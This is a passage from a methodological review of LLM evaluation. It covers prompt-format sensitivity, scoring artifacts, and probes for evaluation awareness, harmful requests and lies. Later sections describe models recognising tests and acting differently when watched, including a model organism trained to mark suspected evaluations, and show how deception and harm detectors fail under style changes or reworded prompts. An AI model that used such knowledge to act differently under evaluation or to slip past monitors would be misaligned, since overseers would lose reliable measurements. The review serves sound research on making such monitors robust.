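Two earlier studies disagreed on whether evaluation awareness grows with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), according to Noël, reported a correlation of +0.600 between the score and model size across 15 models. Manek (2026) reported a relationship of the opposite sign across 11 models, and also that the depth of the highest-scoring layer shifts as models grow. Noël could recheck both results because the data had been released.

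The finding of Chaudhary and colleagues held up after the only correction Noël could make. Choosing the best layer inflates every score, by about 30% of the reported value for the median model. The inflation hardly depends on model size, so subtracting it only lowers the correlation to +0.561. Noël could not run the test with content-free directions, which would have required Chaudhary and colleagues' contrasting prompts and new runs on models with up to 70 billion parameters. The correction also did not vary the wrapper, so the remaining correlation still comes from a single wrapper.

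The position of the best layer is too imprecise a statistic to support Manek's claim that depth shifts with model size, though the shift may be real. Neighbouring layers score so similarly that which one ranks best is nearly arbitrary. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer moved across 26% of the model's depth in the median case and 83% in the worst.

Noël attributes the disagreement about the sign to the wrappers, but there are other possible reasons. The two studies had only two model families in common, and they tested different generations of each. Two of the released score files also appear to have their rows and columns swapped, and the sign of one published relationship depends on which orientation the authors intended.

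Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen models out of their main analysis because the small ones scored surprisingly high, citing reports that test questions had leaked into Qwen's training data. If memorised questions caused the high scores, the small models should score high under any wrapper. In Noël's data, they outscored the large ones under 18 of the 36 wrappers. The wrapper is therefore a plausible alternative explanation, though this result does not rule out leakage.

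### Were the wrappers too diverse?

Both published correlations, which other groups obtained with their own wrappers, fall within the range of Noël's 36 results. Noël cites this in reply to the objection that the range is wide only because the wrappers were unusually diverse, and that it would matter little if it came from framings no researcher would use.

The reply is weaker than it sounds. A correlation must lie between −1 and +1, and the range from −0.988 to +0.939 covers 96% of that interval, so almost any published correlation would have fallen inside it. The wrapper texts are more persuasive, because the three deployment framings in the table above describe a chat, an app and an agent at work, all of which a researcher could reasonably have chosen. Noël concedes that the size of the wrapper effect is specific to this set of 36, which is not a random sample of what researchers write.

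A harder version of the objection is that the wrappers may measure different things. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) counts differences between versions of a prompt as error only if all the versions measure the same thing. Noël's evaluation framings include a benchmark, a certification and a red-team exercise (a deliberate attempt to provoke bad behaviour). A model may recognise one of these more readily than another, in which case some of the interaction reflects a real property of the model. Brennan argues that in such disputes investigators must say which conditions they accept as interchangeable. A paper about how models distinguish an oversight trial from a private chat could defend using one pair of framings, but one that ranks models by "evaluation awareness" in general needs many, whether the variation between framings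 is error or a real difference in what models recognise.

### Other models and other measurements

Four models are very few for estimating a variance between models. Noël repeated the experiment on two more families:

| Family | Sizes | Range of correlations | Share of variance due to the model | Reliability with one wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 0.8% | 0.012 |
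| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 13.1% | 0.263 |

(The reliability for Qwen2.5 is 0.012 here rather than 0.018 because Noël recalculated it under another convention for this comparison.) All three families show both signs, and in each the interaction between model and wrapper is larger than the variance between models. The magnitudes differ, however, with the model's share about 16 times as large in OLMo-2 as in Qwen2.5, and 83% of correlations positive in OLMo-2 compared with 58% in Qwen2.5. For OLMo-2, ten wrappers would be enough for a reliability of 0.80, without any charitable assumption.

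Reliability also depends on how different the compared models are. When Noël added SmolLM2, a family of very small models, to an analysis of three other families, the reliability of comparing families with one wrapper rose from 0.00002 to 0.640. It rose because the new family differed from the others in size, which made the families easier to tell apart, and not because the measurement had improved.

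Similar calculations for other tests give mixed results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares the safety scores of five models on four benchmarks under four scaffolds, which are the programs that run a model and feed it tasks. The reliability is 0.251, and the interaction between model and benchmark makes up about 59% of the variance. With only five models, the 95% interval for reliability runs from 0 to 0.879. Extending the design to eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise the estimated reliability to about 0.51.

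*Measured or Real?* (2026) measures how reliably a test shows which questions are hard for a given model. One prompt configuration gives a reliability of at most 0.65 for every model. Averaging over 32 configurations gives at least 0.85 for every model that performs above chance, but it can't help with a model that is guessing, because no question is really harder for that model than another. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) applies the same approach to tests of what models prefer. It divides the interaction between model and test method by the sum of that interaction and the part that stays the same across methods. A ratio near 1 means that the result describes a particular pairing of model and method. In an invented example where the interaction is 8 and the stable part is 1, the ratio would be 8/9.

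Prompts do not always matter this much. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) reports that the choice among three families of prompts, including its interactions with the model, contributed little variance compared with other sources. But that study measures differences between the items and observations that the models judge, and treats the model as one of the facets to average over. A prompt can have little effect on which items score high and still change which model scores highest.

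## Experiments that change only the format or wording of a prompt

Researchers can test whether a fixed prompt format matters by asking a model the same questions in several formats and comparing its accuracy. They might replace a colon with a dash, write a heading in capitals, reorder the options, label them 1 to 4 instead of A to D, reword the instruction, or ask for the answer in another form. In this crossed design, every question appears in every format with the same right answer, so a systematic difference in scores comes from the prompt. But the scores alone don't show whether the model answered differently or the scoring program misread some of its answers.

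Some changes to a prompt's format or wording also change the task. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to reason step by step and another that adds three solved examples. Both give the model extra help, so a higher score is not a sign of a shortcut. In *EduArt* (2026), a benchmark on art history, models that score above 94% on multiple choice can fall below 25% when they have to complete a text. This gap is not purely an effect of format, because producing an answer is harder than recognising one and the questions may also differ. Changes to punctuation or capitals are easier to interpret. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) applies them in steps, for instance by adding from one to twenty stray punctuation marks to a question.

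### Searching for the best and worst format

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a grammar that splits a prompt format into parts: the field names (such as "Passage" and "Answer"), their capitalisation, the separator after each name, the space between fields and the style of the option labels. Every part except the names has a list of interchangeable values typical of prompts that people write. Combining these values produces hundreds of formats with the same meaning. The prompts also contained one or five solved examples, in which only the formatting changed.

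The researchers define spread as accuracy in the best format minus accuracy in the worst. To measure it directly for 320 formats and 1,000 questions, they would need 320,000 answers. Their program, FormatSpread, needs fewer because it uses Thompson sampling. For each format, the program keeps a probability distribution over that format's accuracy. In each round, it draws a random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on 20 new questions, and updates that format's distribution. A format that gets only 5 of its first 20 questions right will rarely have the highest draw again, so the program uses most of its questions on formats that might be the best. Halfway through, it starts looking for the worst format in the same way. With 51,200 answers, its estimate came within 1 point of the true spread. When the same number of answers was divided equally among the formats,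 the estimate came within 4 points.

On 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with only ten random formats per task, the median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. The paper's best-known figure, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, quotes, is a 76-point spread for Llama 2 13B, but the paper also reports a larger one. With 320 formats, Llama 2 70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, and GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. The 70B model isn't necessarily more sensitive than the smaller ones, because adding formats can only widen the spread.

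In one task, a model reads a short passage and decides which of four kinds of stereotype it involves. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" in the prompt raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the colons probably biased the model towards particular wrong labels.

Sclar and colleagues found no format that was good for every model. When one format beat another on Llama 2 7B, it also beat it on the 13B model only 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. Changing the format could also change which model scored higher. When either the 13B or the 70B model led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a second format 14% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals, so small samples don't explain most of them.

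Format also affects the model's activations. A classifier using the activations of Llama 2 7B identified which of ten formats a prompt used with at least 98% accuracy on every task the researchers analysed. A probe could therefore easily learn format instead of meaning.

### Rewording the instruction

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and removed faulty paraphrases by hand, which left roughly 200 per task. They then tested up to 16 open models with each paraphrase.

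Kendall's W measures how well the resulting rankings agree. It is 1 if every paraphrase of the instruction puts the models in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on fifteen harder reasoning tasks. On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least two paraphrases produced mostly opposite rankings. These are extreme cases from a large set, since 200 paraphrases form almost 20,000 pairs.

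The same small edit could help one model and harm another in the same family. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in the instruction "Write a word that excludes the letter …" raised the accuracy of Flan-T5-XL from 19% to 81% but lowered that of the smaller Flan-T5-large from 54% to 12%. The percentages fit a test of 26 questions, one for each letter of the alphabet, but a rise from 5 right answers to 21 is still too large to be chance. Across all pairs of instructions that differed by this edit, Flan-T5-XL gained 46 percentage points on average.

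They also found that GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 4% of the time when asked which of two words was longer, but 70% of the time when the words were in quotation marks. The 4% is hard to believe, because guessing would give about 50%. Either the model picked the shorter word almost every time, or the scoring program failed to recognise most of its answers.

### How much of the difference comes from scoring

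Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each, and scored the answers in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compares the probabilities the model gives to the options. For open questions, it uses fixed rules to compare the model's text with the expected answer. In the alternative method, another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the question, the right answer and the model's reply, and judges whether the reply matches.

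They then calculated how similarly each pair of templates ranked the models, where a correlation of 1 means identical rankings:

| Benchmark | Models | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With conventional scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, but twelve scores with that standard deviation can span at most about 2.5 points, so the range is probably a mistake. On MATH, the conventional scoring already recognised equivalent expressions, and the judge made almost no difference.

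The wording of the templates may explain why comparing the probabilities of the option letters can fail. One template requires the model to reply with "I have chosen option" and then its choice. A model that follows this instruction starts with "I", so the probabilities of the option letters at the start of the reply are weak evidence of which option it would choose.

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *When Punctuation Matters*. They tested eight open models, and all eight had more stable scores when the method compared probabilities than when it checked written answers by exact match. For Gemma 2 9B, the average standard deviation over formats was about 16 points for written answers and 1.5 for probabilities. But these prompts ended with a field for the answer and included two solved examples in the same format, so an option was the natural continuation.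 Each scoring method seems to work when the prompt leads the model to answer in the form that the method scores, and to fail otherwise.

Scoring therefore explains much of the instability in Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice rankings, and plausibly the 4% score for comparing word lengths. It may also explain part of the earlier results on Llama 2, since using the judge reduced the standard deviation for the 7B chat version from 14.1 points to 1.8.

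It doesn't explain everything, as their own check with human annotators shows. The annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark, under all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The figure was 86% on ARC-Challenge but only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For the other 27%, whether the model was right depended on the template. These changes mostly cancel out in the average, so the averages can be stable even when answers to individual questions aren't. Developers comparing models can often ignore this instability, but it still affects users who ask a question only once.

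The objection also applies only partly to the main results of Sclar and colleagues. For Llama 2, they mostly compared the probabilities of the valid options, so an unusual phrasing of a right answer could not count as an error. However, a model might still write a different answer from the one it ranks highest. Changing a single feature of a format moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases when they matched written answers, and in 11% when they ranked options. The scoring method can also reverse which format scores higher. In the stereotype task, the version with colons scored 78 points lower than the other version when they ranked options, but 28 points higher (61% to 33%) when they matched written answers.

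Whether a scoring failure matters also depends on how people use the model. If a company's software accepts only a single letter, it can't use a correct answer in a full sentence, so exact matching measures the company's problem well. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) avoids both string matching and judges by having models turn a written theory into a program, then running the program on fixed numerical inputs to see what it does.

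### Newer models and attempted remedies

Seleznyov and colleagues compared several ways of reducing the spread, using 52 tasks and ten formats. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters.

Batch calibration did best. Suppose a format makes a model favour option A on every question. The method calculates the average log-probability of each option over a batch of questions and subtracts it, which removes the preference for A. It raised average accuracy on all eight models and significantly reduced the spread on six. But it assumes that the options are right about equally often. When the researchers changed the data so that one answer was right 90% of the time, its performance fell more than any other method's, because it subtracted a preference the model should have had.

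Averaging the probabilities over several formats reduced the spread on four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, since one bad format could distort the average. Fine-tuning the models on examples in varied formats, which seems the most obvious remedy for a fixed confound, raised accuracy substantially but reduced the spread on only one model. It increased the spread on another and made no significant difference on six. When the training examples came from a different dataset, accuracy fell below that of the models without fine-tuning.

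The researchers also tested two much larger models, on ten of the tasks:

| Model | Accuracy | Average spread |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 points |

On individual tasks, the spread of the two larger models still reached 8 to 10 points. Taking a majority vote over several formats reduced the average spread to 2.8 points for DeepSeek V3 and 1.8 for GPT-4.1. The two small models in this comparison varied about as much as they did with written answers and exact matching, so some of the larger models' remaining spread may come from scoring too. Both larger models date from early 2025, so these figures are only a rough guide to current systems.

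*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that the type of prompt still had a significant effect for every combination of model and dataset, though the effect varied by task. The test statistics were larger for questions about values and politics (1,147 on one survey of values) than for tests of knowledge (97 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam). These statistics also grow with the number of answers, so they aren't a direct comparison of effect sizes.

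Choosing one good template for all models does not seem to work either. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the best template was the same across models on only about 30% of datasets, although the gap between the best and worst templates again shrank when the researchers ranked options instead of comparing texts. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) finds, over 132,000 prompt variations, that prompts with higher average scores are also more stable. This could partly be a ceiling effect, because a score near 100% has little room to vary.

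### Reporting results over several prompts

Suppose an evaluator tests two models in two formats:

| | Format 1 | Format 2 | Mean | Spread | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 62% | 76% | 28 points | 62% |
| Model B | 76% | 72% | 74% | 4 points | 72% |

A leads by 14 points in format 1, and B leads by 10 in format 2. On average, A leads by 2 points, which is a fair summary if users write in both formats equally often. But if 70% of requests come in format 2, A will be right 70.4% of the time and B 73.2%.

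The spread shows that A's score depends heavily on format, but it doesn't show which model is better, since a model that scores 25% in every format has a spread of zero. B has the better worst case, which matters most to a company that cannot control how its customers write. If the company can convert every request to format 1, it should choose A.

Mizrahi and colleagues likewise recommend different measures for different purposes. For an application with one fixed prompt, they use a model's best score over all prompts, and advise developers to confirm it on new questions, since the best of many scores is partly luck. For a general comparison of models, they use the mean. On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B reached 74% with its best instruction but averaged 17%, so the choice can matter a great deal. They also propose a combined score, the maximum multiplied by 1 − (maximum − mean). Model A scores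 0.90 × 0.86 = 0.77 and model B scores 0.76 × 0.98 = 0.74, so A still ranks higher despite its large spread.

All these measures can miss changes in individual answers. If a model gets 14 of 100 questions right only in format 1 and another 14 right only in format 2, its spread is zero, even though whether it gets those 28 questions right depends on the format. To find such cases, evaluators have to compare the answers question by question, as Hua and colleagues did with their annotators.

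*EvalSafetyGap* recommends that studies publish at least the exact template, the generation settings, how items are ordered, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining their scores. Readers need the number of variants to interpret a spread or a worst case, because the spread tends to widen and the worst score tends to fall as evaluators try more formats. Readers also need the templates, because a small spread over ten punctuation styles does not show the effect of pasted documents.

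## Probes for evaluation awareness and harmful requests, with format separated from meaning

The simplest way to build a probe for evaluation awareness is to train it on existing text, with benchmark questions as examples of tests and chat-log messages as examples of ordinary use. Benchmark questions tend to have a fixed layout, often with four lettered options, and chat messages rarely do, so format is an aligned confound.

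Other studies build the probe from pairs of prompts written for the purpose, but their test data can still contain the confound. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) uses 203 synthetic pairs to build its probes and the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) to score them. Noël separated these SAD prompts almost perfectly using word counts alone.

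A probe that relies on format is sometimes right, because a model could reasonably take four lettered options as a sign of a test. But it would miss safety tests that developers have disguised as ordinary work, and it would flag exam questions that students paste in.

### Four cells for tests and ordinary requests

Devbunova crossed format with context, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. The tests in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The ordinary requests in conversational format were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. To make ordinary requests in benchmark format, Devbunova had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems. The tests in conversational format were the first lines of dialogues from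 MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning.

Length could also have revealed the label, since the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median ShareGPT message had 113. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew an equal number of ShareGPT messages for each bin, 1,076 in total. This matched length in only those two cells, as the rewritten messages were slightly longer and the MuTual lines were shorter.

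The standard probe learned from the two aligned cells alone, as in earlier work. The paired probe learned from 80% of the pooled data from all four cells, with the rest kept for testing. Both were logistic regressions on the activations at the prompt's last token. These are the shares of prompts that each probe classified as tests at one of the later layers:

| Prompts | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
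|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests, conversational | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests, conversational | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests, benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

With the four cells weighted equally, average accuracy is (98.8 + 0 + 100 + 5.5) / 4 = 51% for the standard probe and (98.5 + 100 + 100 + 92.8) / 4 = 98% for the paired probe. Results at other layers were almost identical.

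Formal language does not explain the standard probe's errors. When DeepSeek-V3 made the ShareGPT messages formal and impersonal without changing their layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests. In an early batch of benchmark-style rewrites, DeepSeek-V3 had sometimes filled in the answer, which partly hid the effect of format. The probe classified 55% to 70% of that batch as tests, and 94% to 95% after Devbunova removed the answers.

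### Did the paired probe learn context or datasets?

Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn context once format no longer predicts the label, but the source of each text still predicts it. In both the training data and the held-out 20%, every test comes from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K or MuTual, and every ordinary request comes from ShareGPT. A probe could classify nearly all the texts correctly by recognising which dataset each came from.

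If the prompts in each cell form a tight cluster in activation space, a linear classifier can divide the four clusters into any two groups, as long as their centres don't lie in one plane. In a space with thousands of dimensions, they rarely will. The paired probe should therefore succeed whenever the four cells can be told apart, whatever the labels mean.

A simple check is to train a second probe with one label for the benchmark-format tests and the conversational requests, and the other label for the remaining two cells. This grouping is unrelated to whether a prompt is a test, so if the second probe also reached 98% accuracy, the original 98% would be weak evidence that the model represents context.

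The cells also contain other cues. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the ordinary requests in benchmark format and none of the real benchmark questions, so its style could separate those two cells. Length could help separate the conversational cells. Devbunova also kept only the first line of each MuTual dialogue, and describes the result as an approximation. This leaves out the task that made the dialogue a test, so the remaining small talk is a test only in the sense that it comes from a test dataset.

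Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests used to test whether models refuse. Neither probe classified any of them as a test. We would expect this if the paired probe had learned to recognise particular datasets. But the model itself may not treat a bare harmful request as a test, in which case the probe could be reading the model correctly.

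To decide between these explanations, researchers would need several sources for each cell, such as five sets of conversational tests, several chat logs, and real requests that users themselves had laid out as multiple-choice questions. They would train the probe on all but one source per cell, test it on the held-out sources, and repeat this with different sources held out. They would also need to have a single model rewrite the texts in all four cells, so that its style doesn't reveal the label. Accuracy near 98% would then mean that the probe had learned something general about tests, while a drop to about 50% would mean that it had only learned to recognize the particular datasets.

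### Probes tested on new sources

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran part of this experiment in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They trained probes for ten Gemma models on a separate set of contrasting prompts, then scored them on Devbunova's four cells. The AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75 at the best layer, and between 0.46 and 0.60 when averaged over layers. The best-layer figures are probably somewhat inflated, like those Noël corrected. Some information about context seems to carry over, but much less than the paired probe's accuracy would suggest. The comparison isn't exact, since the models and training prompts also differ.

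They also asked models directly whether the prompts were tests. The highest AUROC on the four cells was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova used, scored 0.491, compared with 0.644 on a set of chat transcripts where format and context were not crossed. It classified more than 90% of the real benchmark questions as tests, but also nearly all the rewritten user requests.

Nayan and colleagues nevertheless argue that models have an internal representation of testing that does not depend on format. They trained a probe on SAD prompts for Gemma 2 9B and tested it on altered versions of other SAD prompts. The probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, while the model's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. But each alteration in this experiment added the same text to every prompt, such as an instruction to answer in JSON or a notice that the assistant is undergoing testing.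 The differences between the two halves of SAD, including differences in format, remained, so the probe could have kept using them.

Matched pairs can remove format differences from the training data. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs in which one prompt announces a real user and the other an AI evaluator. In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the resulting direction reached an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. A comparison with random directions supports their view that this is more than a general property of activations. However, the test set consisted of messages from WildChat (another chat log) and items from MASK (an honesty benchmark), so format was again correlated with the label.

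Within MASK, where every prompt is a test, Heidari and colleagues also compared the probe's score for each prompt with how openly the model's output referred to being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in absolute value at every layer, and in four of the six models its peak was lower than the peak for random directions. This is weak evidence against the probe, because at least 93.9% of the outputs contained no sign of awareness, which left little variation to predict.

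### Labels for individual prompts

All these studies label prompts by source, which shows whether a prompt came from a test but not whether the model recognised it as one. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to produce its own labels. They first trained it on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most remarks about testing from the model's reasoning but kept the sign.

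When the system prompt identified the model as one of the fictional models, it used the sign in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, 14.8% to WildChat and 5.0% to HarmBench. When the prompt also stated that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset the researchers tried, including MMLU, so the sign does not depend on format alone. The low rate on HarmBench also makes the second explanation of Devbunova's result more plausible, because this model rarely treated bare harmful requests as tests either.

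When each prompt has its own label, researchers can score a probe within one dataset, where format usually varies less than between a benchmark and a chat log. Donnelly and colleagues did this with ten probes on four datasets. A direction built from the same 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used had a median AUROC of 0.485. Three other directions built from contrasting prompts did about as well, and the best of the remaining six probes reached 0.661.

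These low scores don't prove that the probes in earlier studies relied on format. Donnelly and colleagues built the probes on the original Qwen model, and the special training may have changed how the model represents tests. They also studied only one specially trained model. When they added the 16-pair direction to its activations, the rate of section signs on HarmBench rose from 5% to 41%, so the direction can evidently influence the behaviour despite predicting it poorly.

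Some models may themselves rely on format to recognise tests. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain their reasoning. A larger model then sorted the explanations. For the three models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, format and artificial details, such as invented names, made up 90% to 96% of the main reasons they gave, compared with 60% to 66% for the two largest. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, though, and format was a good guide to the right answer in the study's datasets.

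Singh and Chaudhary also took 200 prompts that the models had classified as tests and rewrote them to resemble workplace messages or system logs. On average, this changed the classification of 48% of them. This result is more direct evidence that wording and layout matter, but the figure may be too high. Every prompt started out classified as a test, so even random changes in the models' answers would count as successes.

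### Harmful requests with the harm removed

Wang and colleagues studied probes for harmful requests in a similar way. They trained classifiers on the last-layer activations at the final token in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmful prompts came from published lists and the harmless ones from collections of everyday instructions and questions such as Alpaca, so the source of the prompts was an aligned confound here too.

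The probes missed most harmful prompts from new sources. After training on Alpaca and one list of harmful prompts, they correctly classified 79% to 95% of the prompts in Dolly, another collection of harmless instructions, as harmless. But they flagged at most 31% of the prompts in HarmBench and 43% of those in AdvBench, and in some cases almost none. Probes on the largest models did no better than probes on the small ones.

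A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, was 84% to 100% accurate on data like the training data, nearly matching the probes. As with Noël's word counts, this doesn't prove that the probes used the same cues. The gap between probes and such baselines is larger on other tasks. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a probe for whether a text is positive or negative reached an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for a word-count baseline.

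To separate harm from sentence structure, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in four of the lists with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. They then had it reword these cleaned sentences from two of the lists, so that the content stayed harmless but the phrasing changed. The accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, were:

| Content | Original phrasing | New phrasing |
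|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99.5% | not tested |
| Harmless | 20.6% | 96.0% |

Across all combinations of models and training data, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of the cleaned sentences, for an accuracy of 8% to 37%. This was 63 to 91 percentage points below the original accuracy. Rewording then raised accuracy to between 83% and 100%. Probes at earlier layers did about as badly on new sources. Logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the cleaned sentences, with accuracies of roughly 23% to 30%.

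The probes clearly respond to what Wang and colleagues call instructional patterns, phrasing that is common in the harmful lists. We can draw only limited conclusions from the recovery on the reworded sentences, because a probe that classified every unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would also score well on them. The poor results on HarmBench and AdvBench suggest that the probes may do something like this, but those lists also differ in topic from the training data. The crossed design still lacks one test, which is to reword the original harmful requests in the same way and count how many the probe still flags.

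Wang and colleagues also blame trigger words. They tested the probes on harmless questions that contain alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. But many harmful prompts also ask how to do something, so the "how to" phrasing could have caused some of these false alarms. Replacing "kill" with "stop" in the same question would isolate the effect of the word.

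Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. They take this to mean that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding. But they asked about the original prompts, for which word counts also predicted harmfulness well, rather than the cleaned ones. They also didn't train probes on the cleaned sentences, which paired training would require. Their results therefore cover probes with ordinary training and don't show whether a crossed training set would produce better ones.

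### Confounds that nobody crossed

A crossed design shows whether a detector follows the label or a confound, but only for the confounds it crosses. Devbunova's four cells showed that the standard probe relied on format, but they couldn't show whether the paired probe relied on source. Rewriting examples to fill empty cells can also introduce a new confound, such as the style of the model that rewrote them.

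Researchers cannot cover every combination of confounds and labels either. Ten confounds with two values each, crossed with two labels, would require 2¹¹ = 2,048 cells. Many confounds, such as the wording of Noël's 36 pairs of framings or the style of the statements used to test deception probes, also have no fixed list of values.

Donnelly and colleagues found an uncrossed confound in BBH, a benchmark of reasoning tasks and one of their four datasets. Every prompt in their version began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted whether the section sign would appear, with an AUROC of 0.973. Crossing benchmark format with conversational format would not have revealed this, because both words occur within the same benchmark. The direction built from 16 matched pairs scored 0.931 on BBH but was close to chance on the other three datasets. Researchers who used only BBH could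 easily have reported the direction as an excellent detector of evaluation awareness.

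## Lie and deception detectors tested on new styles, personas and unprompted lies

In most of this research, a model lies if it states something it believes to be false. Deception also covers misleading someone by leaving things out. Language models rarely lie spontaneously, so researchers who need examples usually tell models to lie. They ask a model the same question under two system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message), one demanding an honest answer and the other a false one. They then train a probe to distinguish the model's activations under the two prompts.

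The order to lie changes more than the honesty of the answer, and each of these changes is an aligned confound:

- The instruction itself: an order to lie precedes every lie. Later activations carry information about the prompt, so a probe can detect the order without evaluating the answer.
- Compliance: developers train models to be honest, so a lie breaks a standing rule. Some datasets strengthen this link by putting the same true statement after an order to be honest and after an order to be dishonest. The statement then obeys one order and disobeys the other.
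- Likelihood: a question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model usually finds the right answer more probable. When von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compared honest answers with falsehoods told in role-play, the honest one was likelier in 83% of pairs.
- Style: a model may lie in a different tone. In examples from Gemma 3, Google's open-weight family, honest answers state the fact plainly, while one lie opens with "Absolutely!" and another calls an invented plant pigment fascinating.

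### Pirates, poets and robots

Those examples come from *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), which trained probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once honestly and once when instructed to lie, and the probe took the activations at the answer's last token as input. On held-out questions, the AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model.

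Kumar then added a line to both system prompts, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate." Each of the eight styles, which included childlike, robotic, poetic and sarcastic, had 200 honest and 200 lying answers. The mean AUROC fell to 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. Kumar attributes this to larger models imitating a style more faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probe had learned.

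If narrow training data caused the problem, more varied data should fix it. Kumar therefore retrained the 4B and 27B probes on the original answers plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four. The mean AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B probe and 0.983 for the 27B probe. Kumar concludes that the poor result at 27B came entirely from the training data.

But the comparison also changed the layer that the 27B probe read. These are its mean scores on the same four unseen styles:

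| Training data | Layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 27 | 0.485 |
| Plain answers | 34 | 0.921 |
| Plain answers and four styles | 34 | 0.983 |

Almost nine-tenths of the improvement came before the probe was trained on any styled answers. On childlike answers, the score rose from 0.441 to 1.000 without this training. Sarcastic answers were harder, with a score of 0.793 at the new layer and 0.932 after training on styled answers. The 4B probe trained on plain answers has two averages for these styles, 0.778 and 0.916.

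So the collapse at 27B depends partly on the choice of layer. The plain answers gave Kumar no good reason to prefer one layer to the other, because every layer beyond the first 30% of each model scored above 0.996 on them. An ordinary test also failed to distinguish between D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers. Kumar selected the new layer during the retraining, so the styled answers may have helped to find it. If they did, varied data is useful partly for choosing which layer's activations to read.

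### Failed lies that look like successful ones

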